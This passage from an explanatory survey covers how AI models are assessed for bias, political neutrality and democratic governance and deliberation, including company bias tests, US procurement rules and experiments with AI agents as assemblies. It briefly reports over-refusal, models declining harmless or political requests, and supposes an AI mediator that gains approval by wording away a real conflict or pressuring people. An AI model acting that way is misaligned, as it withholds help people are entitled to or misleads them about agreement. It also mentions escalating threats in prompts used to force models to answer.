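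Sampling from many prompts greatly reduced the error. Gan and colleagues took the average over 360 prompts as their reference and tried to estimate it from 200 answers per model. Their estimates were off by an average of 10.6 percentage points when the answers all came from a single prompt, and by 1.9 when they were drawn at random from all the prompts. Some of the disagreement between bias tests could therefore disappear if developers used more wordings and more items. (Guey and colleagues project that Marked Personas would need about 248 items instead of 40 to rank such similar models reliably.) However, the reference is an average over different tasks, roles and tones, and estimating it more reliably does not make it a valid measure of bias.

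On the second reading, weak correlations between bias tests are not a defect. Desai and colleagues compare such tests to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together, and a weak correlation between two of them is no reason to drop either. Similarly, a stereotyped guess about a pronoun, an unequal loan decision and a cold reference letter could be separate faults with separate causes. Gan and colleagues collected answers that hint at this. When models had to choose an answer and explain it, in 31% of cases the choice matched the stereotype but the explanation did not endorse it. An auditor who scored the choices would therefore report a different amount of bias from one who scored the explanations.

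Both readings are probably partly true. The short tests are too noisy to rank similar models, and it is hard to explain by noise alone why WinoBias and Hiring give results in opposite directions. Existing data cannot show how much of the disagreement each reading explains, but three kinds of evidence could.

The most direct way to check whether noise explains the low correlations between tests is to lengthen each test until it gives a stable ranking, using models that differ enough to rank. If the correlations then rose towards 1, noise would have been the main problem. If they stayed low, the tests would have to differ in what they measure or how they measure it.

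A complete multi-trait multi-method study could distinguish between those two possibilities. Researchers would test stereotyped guesses, unequal decisions and unequal descriptions, each in several formats. If the tests of unequal decisions agreed with each other across formats but not with the tests of stereotyped guesses, that would be strong evidence for distinct kinds of bias. If the scores instead agreed mainly between tests that shared a format, the tests would mostly be measuring how models respond to formats such as multiple choice or answers scored by an AI judge.

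Researchers could also check whether each score predicts how a model behaves in use. A hiring test should predict whom the model shortlists from real applications, and a test of letters should predict the letters that users receive. If each score predicted only its own harm, both would be worth keeping, and averaging them would hide information a buyer needs. If neither predicted anything outside the test, better agreement between them would matter little.

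Refusal is an example of such a split. A model can fail by helping with a dangerous request or by turning down a harmless one, and early refusal tests covered only the first fault. Developers then built separate tests for the second, called over-refusal. In the data of Desai and colleagues, models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42, so a single "refusal" score would have let the two faults cancel out. OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, also correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with any of the capability tests in the comparison.

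## Political neutrality

A chatbot that refuses to discuss abortion stays out of the argument, but it is no help to a student who wants to understand the debate. People who ask for politically neutral chatbots can mean at least four things:

- Abstention: the model takes no side of its own.
- Equal treatment: the model responds to opposite requests with the same willingness and care.
- Mirroring: the model's answers reflect the spread of opinion in some public.
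- Following the evidence: the model reports what the evidence supports, even where that favours one side.

A request for both sides of abortion policy differs from a request for both sides of whether the measles vaccine causes autism, because large studies have settled the second question and found that the vaccine does not cause autism.

| | Abortion policy | Vaccine and autism |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Sets out both cases and endorses neither | Does the same, so a reader may think the question is open |
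| Equal treatment | Makes both cases equally well | Makes both cases equally well, so one of them misleads |
| Mirroring | Gives each position its weight in opinion polls | Gives the false claim as much weight as it has believers |
| Following the evidence | Reports findings, such as how bans affect the number of abortions, but no moral verdict | Says there is no link and explains why some people believe in one |

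An answer about abortion can come close to meeting all four demands because evidence alone cannot settle the moral question, but no answer about the vaccine can come close. Many political questions fall between these two. For example, economists still disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates, and someone has to decide how much agreement makes a question settled.

Mirroring public opinion also requires choosing which public to mirror, because opinion on abortion differs between countries and decades. Even after that choice, a model could mirror opinion in different ways. If 60% of a country's people want abortion to be legal in most cases, the model could report that split in every answer. It could also argue for legal abortion in 60% of conversations and against it in the rest, which would match the polls but take a side every time.

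### Questionnaires

Many researchers have measured political slant by giving models a questionnaire written for people. One popular questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent chooses one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on two scales, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian).

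*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that ten of 12 earlier studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test had instructed the model to pick an option. The researchers tried ten models without that instruction. Four never gave an answer that the test could score, and even the most compliant model gave no scorable answer to about a quarter of the statements. The researchers then read 100 of the unscorable replies. The model argued both sides in 63 of them and refused to answer in only six. The questionnaire has no option for arguing both sides, although that is what abstention calls for.

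The effect of stronger instructions varied by model. The instructions escalated from "only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models hardly ever complied, while the Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying once the threats began.

Small changes of wording also affected the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. In a last experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B had to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual answer on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 23. Every reversal was from agreement to disagreement, which suggests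 that the multiple-choice format itself had made the models more likely to agree.

Both models nevertheless stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice question. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the questionnaire on similar grounds: it is practical to use on millions of responses, and earlier work found that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. So a questionnaire can probably show which way a model leans when it has to choose, but it is a poor guide to how far the model leans or what it does in ordinary use. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also had models classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A news service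 could not have predicted either fault from a model's position on a chart.

### Realistic requests

*IssueBench* (2025) tests models on the kind of writing that people ask them to do. Its developers drew on five collections of real conversations with chatbots, from which they took 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing tasks. They worded each issue in three ways and put every wording into every template:

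212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts

An evaluator gives a model many of these prompts and records whether each text it writes is for the issue, against it or neutral. The model has an "issue bias" if it consistently takes the same stance. With so many templates, no single phrase can swing the result as one did for GPT-3.5.

By this definition, a model that is always neutral on an issue also has a bias. The developers accept this and point out that some issue biases are desirable. For example, most people would want a model to consistently reject the claim that vaccines cause autism, which counts as an issue bias. The benchmark measures a model's positions but does not assess which positions it should take.

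### Asking the users

Another approach is to ask readers to judge political slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans, who did not know which model had written which. The respondents made 180,126 assessments. They, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning. Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

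When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence, readers found them less slanted, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

These ratings measure a model's slant relative to its readers' views. If American opinion moved left, the same answers would begin to look neutral. Readers who believe that vaccines cause autism would also probably rate a correct answer as slanted. Westwood and his colleagues mostly chose questions about values, which facts cannot resolve, and they doubt that their respondents mistook facts for slant. They still recommend using perceived slant as only one criterion among several.

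### The companies' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test of political bias in late 2025. Each company designed its own test, chose the topics and used one of its own models as the judge.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of equal treatment. The evaluators write two requests on one topic from opposing sides, for example one from a Democratic and one from a Republican view of health care. The model answers both, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three criteria:

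- Even-handedness: are the two answers similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence? Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives: does an answer acknowledge the other side's arguments?
- Refusals: does the model decline the request?

The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and its tasks range from persuasive essays to jokes. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic treats the first four models as tied. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but in only 46% of its answers. A model can therefore score highly on even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays.

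The test conditions were not quite equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini had none. A system prompt is the set of instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. Claude's prompt included an instruction to be even-handed, and Anthropic says that such prompts can make a substantial difference. GPT-5's score therefore may not reflect how ChatGPT behaves when people use it.

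Anthropic compared Claude's verdicts on even-handedness with GPT-5's, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the verdicts are reliable, although two AI judges can make the same mistake. Claude and GPT-5 differed most on Llama 4, as Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the judge treats such answers.

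OpenAI's test grades every answer on its own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version says the country "is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, looks for five faults:

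- User invalidation: dismissing the user's view, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: repeating and amplifying the user's slant.
- Personal political expression: presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: stressing one legitimate view when the user did not ask for one side.
- Political refusals: declining a political question without a valid reason.

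The judge then gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst-case scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Bias appeared mainly on charged prompts, and more on liberal ones than on conservative ones. That difference is hard to interpret because the liberal and conservative versions of a prompt are not equivalent. For example, one "liberal neutral" prompt is about why conservatives oppose immigrants coming over the southern border, while its conservative counterpart is about the biggest costs of an open border.

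OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any political bias. Most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, the rate of bias among political answers could be as high as 1%.

A model that told both conservatives and liberals they were right could do well on Anthropic's main measure, because it would treat both sides equally, but OpenAI's judge would give it a lower score for escalation. Anthropic's high scores are also compatible with the left-leaning answers that respondents saw in the study by Westwood and his colleagues, because a model may write essays for either side equally well on request and still lean left when a user simply asks a question.

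Both companies also train their models towards the behaviour they test. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A good score therefore shows that the training worked by the company's own definition, and it is less informative to people who prefer another definition. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so critics can change them and rerun the test. OpenAI published examples and a simplified version of its instructions. Both tests deal mainly with American politics and cover text answers, and Anthropic's assesses only one reply at a time. Neither test measures whether a slanted chatbot changes votes, which researchers study with persuasion experiments.

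Anthropic still included a section on political bias and even-handedness in a June 2026 model report. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would share further improvements. The scores above are for 2025 models and do not apply to their successors.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) draws on philosophy and political science to argue that no AI model can be neutral. With the steps spelled out, the main argument runs roughly as follows:

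1. A neutral response would favour no side of a political question.
2. Every answer to a political question involves taking some kind of position, if only through its choice of words and facts.
3. Refusing to answer favours a side too, often the one that gains if nothing changes.
4. So no response is neutral.

Abortion illustrates the second premise, since "foetus" and "unborn child" each suit one side and no common word suits both. The paper adds the technical argument that the texts a model learns from, and the people who rate its answers during training, may be biased, often unintentionally. It also argues that nobody can fully evaluate neutrality. An evaluator who calls an answer slanted has to say where the middle is, which is itself disputed. For example, the opposite of a request to defend a ban on abortion after six weeks could be a request to defend having no limit at all or a request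 to defend a limit at 24 weeks, depending on what the other side wants.

The argument shows that a model cannot be neutral in every respect at once. The paper goes on to propose ways of approximating neutrality that could be useful in particular settings, and these only need to specify the respect in which the model should be neutral. Evaluators can count how often a model refuses each party's requests. Deciding whether it cites weaker evidence for one side takes more judgement, but two careful readers can check each other's work. Anthropic concedes that the more respects a test includes, the fewer models will pass, and says it "picked a happy medium". As with fairness, a test can therefore support only a narrow claim, such as that a model treated the tested pairs of requests alike, and a critic can object that those pairs put the political middle in the wrong place.

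### US federal rules

The American government now requires the language models it buys to be politically neutral. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells agencies to buy only models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt and evaluations. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not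 fix the breach, the vendor pays for removing the model.

The order cites real failures, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (Axios, 2025) notes that the order's definition of bias leans towards the government's own position on contested issues. The order counts the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. If an official asks a model whether employers discriminate by race, truth-seeking requires the model to report evidence such as the résumé experiment in which employers favoured white-sounding names. But if the answer also discusses unconscious bias as a possible cause, it could count as DEI under the order's wording.

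The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. It repeats the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for information such as system prompts and the results of bias tests, for example tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo sets no pass mark. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

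Agencies have filled the gap differently. The Department of Energy (2026), in a letter with the same title, requires contractors to test for bias, using prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible, and to verify their compliance every year. If a contractor does not correct a failure, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. Under its clause, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Read literally, this would protect the viewpoint that vaccines cause autism, although the clause also requires accuracy.

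The General Services Administration, which arranges contracts that many agencies use, has loosened its rule after first tightening it. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the March 2026 draft required "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles, while the June draft required contractors to "ensure" compliance. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" along with the ban on partisan judgements, and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models factual and objective. But the government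 may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time, so a contractor can make reasonable efforts and still fail. Formal rulemaking is still to come, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

In a memo quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, objects that the strategy never defines the term. On 20 October the department issued templates for contracts and for the documents that vendors must provide. Harper (2026) writes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory, but that each part of the department may adapt the wording to the risk of what it is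 buying.

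## Democratic quality: how a system is governed and how well it deliberates

A chatbot can treat both political parties alike even if nobody outside the company had a say in how it behaves, so whether it is democratic is a separate question. "Democratic" can describe how people make the system's rules, such as who decides which requests a chatbot refuses. It can also describe a discussion the system takes part in, such as one where it mediates between citizens who disagree. Finally, it can describe the system's effect on a country, such as swaying voters or causing the harms to democracy that assessors look for under HUDERIA, a Council of Europe method. To measure an effect on a country, an evaluator needs evidence that the system caused it. Rule-making and discussion can be examined more directly, by finding out who decided what and how people reasoned.

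*Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that scholars of AI and democracy often rely on different conceptions of democracy, sometimes without stating them, and so fail to address one another's arguments. Political scientists faced the same problem when they began to score countries on democracy.

### How political scientists score countries

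The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, scores nearly every country. It publishes five main indices, each from 0 to 1, for different conceptions of democracy: electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian. A country with clean elections and weak courts can score well on the electoral index and worse on the liberal one, and readers can choose the index that fits their own view of democracy.

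Each index still needs a rule for combining its parts. The electoral index has five: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression and the right to vote. It gives equal weight to the weighted average of these parts and to their product. If a country scores 0 on clean elections and 1 on everything else, the average is 0.75, because clean elections carry a quarter of the weight, but the product is 0, so the index is 0.375. The rule reflects a judgement that a free press only partly makes up for rigged elections.

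Many of the parts depend on opinion, such as how freely opposition parties can operate. V-Dem asks several experts, usually at least five per country, and they do not all use the answer scale in the same way. One expert may choose "somewhat restricted" for conditions that another would call "mostly free". A statistical model estimates the true level, which cannot be observed directly, along with where each expert draws the line between answers and how reliable each expert is. Some experts rate several countries, and many also rate the same short descriptions of imaginary countries, where any differences in the ratings must come from the experts. The published score has a margin of error that widens when the experts disagree. The model cannot correct a mistake that they all share, such as general pessimism about the state of the world.

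### Who makes the rules

No comparable body of experts scores the governance of AI companies, but *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale for it. The paper calls a process democratic if it involves "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage". This differs from the common use of "democratising AI" to mean making it widely available, since a company can give everyone its model and still decide alone how it behaves.

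Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, record how much power a company or government has handed over to a democratic process. They illustrate the levels with rules on how an AI system may persuade people.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs | A public panel makes recommendations, which the company interprets |
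| L2 | Specifies | The panel writes the rules, which apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Binds | The panel's rules apply as written, unless a procedure fixed in advance finds them infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a set condition is met, such as the planned release of a model |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes run |

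The level does not measure the quality of the process. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 for its decisions about individual posts on the company's platforms because those decisions are binding, but it was not designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they are at L1 because they only inform the company.

Ovadya and colleagues therefore add a "system card", a list of questions about quality. Some concern the process: whether participants are representative and well informed, whether they weigh the issue properly, whether the decision is specific enough to act on, whether the process resists manipulation and whether outsiders can follow it. Others concern whether the company can bind itself and whether the public knows about the process, takes part and accepts the result. The card ends with a judgement about how much power the process can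 be trusted with.

Two assessors who read the same charter should usually agree on the level, because the level depends on who can veto what. They could more easily disagree about the card, because most of its questions begin "to what extent". A level is also hard to interpret without knowing which decision it covers, since a company could reach L4 for its chatbot's tone of voice while staying at L0 for the release of dangerous models. Ovadya and colleagues leave open which decisions should be democratic, but they see a stronger case when a decision greatly affects people who cannot opt out.

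A higher level is not always better, because it can bind a company to a decision that a badly informed panel made. Libertarians also object that people should choose for themselves how they use AI. Ovadya and colleagues agree for most decisions, but not for those that affect other people or society as a whole.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, made the best-documented attempt to let the public write a model's rules. Anthropic trains its models partly by Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers replaced the company's list with one drawn from 1,002 American adults.

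The participants used Polis, a website where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and add their own. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and those they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, on the ground that the model could not do it.

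To choose among the rest, they sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes and calculated a "group-aware consensus" for each statement:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The cut-off was about 0.72. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, roughly the real proportion. If 95% of A and 70% of B support a statement, it has 87% support overall, but its consensus score is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67, so it fails. A statement with 87% support in each group scores 0.76 and passes. The formula gives the smaller group some protection, which complicates the description in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) of the process as a kind of majority rule. But it protects only groups that the sorting method finds, so a small minority spread across both groups cannot block a statement.

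The researchers, not the participants, chose the cut-off. They set it so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they thought a list of similar length would be safer for training.

The sample left people out as well. It matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not allow the researchers to match it on race. The researchers also screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because earlier trials with such people had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public that the system would affect. The votes also don't show why people approved of what they did.

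The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on *BBQ*, the test of stereotyped answers, than the one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well in language and mathematics. These results do not establish that the model does what the public asked. Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of how closely it follows the principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely it follows each one.

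Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise at L1 because it informed Anthropic, which later used one of the clauses to train a released model. The exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's statements, and L3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt the result.

### Scoring a discussion

Voting on statements differs from discussing them. Deliberative democrats hold that a decision gains its authority partly from discussion in which people give reasons and listen to one another. Their standard measure of such discussion is the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed in 2003 for parliamentary debates. Trained readers code each speech for how fully the speaker justifies a demand, whether the speaker appeals to the common good or offers a compromise, and how respectfully the speaker treats other people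 and their arguments.

AQuA, an automated version, uses language-model components trained on such human codings. It can score thousands of discussions, but it has the same limits as the index. A lobbyist can score well by giving elaborate reasons, praising opponents and proposing a compromise without meaning any of it. A single total can also hide which quality is missing, because the qualities don't always occur together. In a study of 29 parliamentary debates, elaborate justification was almost unrelated to respect for opposing arguments.

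In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) wanted to measure whether people had reasoned together, not only whether they had spoken well. They calculate their Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) from a survey that participants complete before and after a discussion. One of their cases was a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Jurors responded to statements, which the researchers call considerations, such as "Erosion from the Bloomfield Track is permanently damaging the coral reefs". They also ranked five options, from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it.

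The idea behind the index is that two people who see an issue alike should want similar things, and two who see it differently should disagree about what to do to a similar degree. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how similar their views on the considerations are and how similar their rankings of the options are. Both figures are Spearman correlations, which run from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. The index depends on the gap between them. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes it as

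DRI = 1 − (2 / n) × Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

where C is a person's ratings of the considerations, P their ranking of the options, ρ the correlation and n the number of pairs. A group of three people has three pairs:

| Pair | Similarity on considerations | Similarity on options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ann and Cy | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Cy | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

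The gaps add up to 0.8, so the index is 1 − (2/3)(0.8) = 0.47. Ann and Cy disagree about nearly everything, but they lower the index no more than Ann and Ben, who mostly agree. A group whose members disagree can still have a high index if their disagreements make sense given their reasons.

Flechtner gives its range as −1 to 1, but his formula can go lower. Two people who rate every consideration alike but rank the options in opposite orders have a gap of 2, so their index is 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. Five people who rate every consideration alike but split three against two, with the two sides ranking the options in opposite orders, score −1.4. As groups of this kind grow, the lowest score rises towards −1. *How Deliberation Happens* plots each pair of people as a point on a graph and measures the point's distance from the diagonal, where the two similarities are equal. That distance is the gap divided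 by √2. In the original method, researchers then rescale the average distance by the largest one possible for the group, which is meant to keep the index between −1 and 1. Flechtner's fixed factor of 2 matches this rescaling only when groups are large.

The difference matters little for most real groups, which score above zero, but it makes scores from different studies harder to compare. *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) provides a software package for the index with both an original and an adjusted formula. The package also tests whether the link between a group's considerations and its preferences could be due to chance.

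On the Bloomfield Track jury, the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before the discussion, jurors largely agreed about the considerations but not about what to do. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this to misleading claims from both sides of the public campaign. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied. In one of the studies, a control group that only answered the survey twice showed no such improvement.

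The index has a weakness that matters for AI. People who give identical answers to every question have no gaps, so they score a perfect 1 even if they never speak to each other. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that conformity on both parts of the survey would raise the score. They reply that in their forums, pairs who kept disagreeing also became more consistent, and that participants answered in private, where conforming brought no reward. Neither reply applies to five copies of one language model, which may give the same answers without deliberating or seeking a reward.

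### Language models as an assembly

In a study from August 2026, Flechtner, a researcher at the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, applied the measures to groups of five AI agents. Each group answered the DRI survey, discussed a topic for two rounds, then answered the survey again. The topics came from 12 real citizens' assemblies, on subjects such as climate policy, health care and bioethics. Flechtner used 11 set-ups based on models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and two of the set-ups mixed models from different companies. Some groups were told only to deliberate, others were given a fuller description of good deliberation, and control groups answered the survey twice without discussion. Flechtner ran each combination five times, for a total of 11 × 12 × 3 × 5 = 1,980 runs.

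Because of the blind spot, Flechtner also measured diversity, defined as the average distance between participants' complete sets of survey answers. The survey figures for AI groups in this table come from the groups given the fuller instructions.

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (AQuA, 0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Diversity before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
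| Diversity after discussion | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The agents scored about as well on AQuA for courtesy and willingness to give reasons as people in Europolis, a European deliberative poll. Their reasoning improved about 30% as much as the humans' did, and they started with about a third of the diversity. People converged during discussion, while the agents diverged slightly. In the transcripts, the agents seldom defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different parts of a shared view.

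The 30% is a rough figure, because the margin of error runs from −0.004 to 0.076 for the agents' gain and from 0.026 to 0.196 for the human gain. Results also varied by topic. The largest gain, about 0.24, came from a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, while the index fell for Swiss health care reform and begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that the agents do worst where values conflict most, though he treats findings about single topics as only suggestive.

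The experiment's design caused some of the similarity. Most groups used one model with the same instructions for every agent, and Flechtner turned off the setting that adds randomness to the model's answers. But mixing models raised the starting diversity only to about 9.5, so identical models with identical instructions cannot fully explain the similarity. The survey after the discussion also reminded each agent of its earlier answers, which may have discouraged changes.

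Flechtner tried to supply the missing diversity with personas. For three topics, he sorted the real participants into five clusters by their views on the considerations. A language model wrote a profile of each viewpoint, without details such as age or occupation. A second model had to be able to recover the main views from the profile. Each of the five agents received one profile. In 60 discussions with two models, starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI did not improve. Its change of −0.058 was not statistically significant.

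Both parts of the index rose among people, with average agreement up by 0.077 on considerations and by 0.104 on preferences. Among the agents with personas, average agreement rose by 0.066 on considerations but, unexpectedly, hardly changed on preferences (−0.008). Flechtner infers that the agents tend to adjust their values to fit their preferred policies. The figures do not quite support this, because such an adjustment should have made the agents more consistent and raised the index. A simpler explanation is that an agent that kept its ranking may only have been following its instructions, which were to adopt its viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions". Giving each of the five clusters one seat also represented participants unequally. On the energy topic, one persona stood for a single participant and another for 14.

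The study gives good reason not to treat a polite exchange between models as a substitute for an assembly of citizens. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) likewise argues against replacing the public with simulated participants in policy decisions. Flechtner does not object to models that translate, summarise or help with moderation, as long as people still do the reasoning. He did not test models trained specifically to deliberate, or mixed groups of people and models.

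### A mediator that words disagreement away

The measures' results differ most when a mediator wins approval by hiding a conflict. In a hypothetical town, half the residents want to close a forest road and half want to upgrade it. An AI mediator proposes, "We should protect the forest while making sure that residents can travel safely." Nearly everyone approves, but nobody has changed their mind about the road.

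The statement would score very high on an approval rating and on the consensus formula from the constitution experiment, where 95% support on both sides gives 0.90. It would probably score well on AQuA too, because it is courteous and appeals to the common good. The DRI would not change, because people rank actual options in its survey and their rankings are the same as before. The system card of Ovadya and colleagues should also reveal the problem, since one of its criteria is whether a decision is specific enough to carry out.

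The DRI can detect some forms of pressure. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cy all adopt the same ranking to please the mediator but keep their old views on the considerations. The gaps become 0.3, 1.3 and 0.9, and the index falls from 0.47 to −0.67. But if the mediator also persuades them to share the same views on the considerations, the index rises to 1, whether its arguments are good or bad.

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, collects people's written opinions on a political question and drafts statements that the whole group might accept. It predicts how each person would rank the drafts, presents the most promising one to the group, and revises that draft using their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and, as *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports, rated them higher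 for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. Its developers also found that participants' views often moved closer together and that successful statements included points from the minority.

Flechtner argues that these results fit two explanations. Participants may have taken in one another's reasons, or the machine may have found wording that suited everyone. Participants exchanged texts through the machine instead of talking to each other, and a high ranking measures only satisfaction with a statement. Evidence that their views converged suggests that the machine did more than polish the wording, but views can converge without people weighing one another's reasons. A DRI survey before and after mediation would help distinguish between the explanations, especially if it included questions about concrete policies.

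Participants' ratings also leave out people who chose not to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. An AI mediator could therefore get high ratings from participants and still make the group less representative.

Another approach is to compare a model's influence with that of a well-run deliberation. *DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading models. Its standard was the deliberative poll, in which a sample of the public studies and debates an issue and then answers a survey. People who talked to the models tended to change their views in the same direction as participants in earlier deliberative polls. This is mildly reassuring about where the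 models lead people, but a model could produce the same shift by telling users what informed people think, without helping them reason about the issue.

### Democracy as counting preferences

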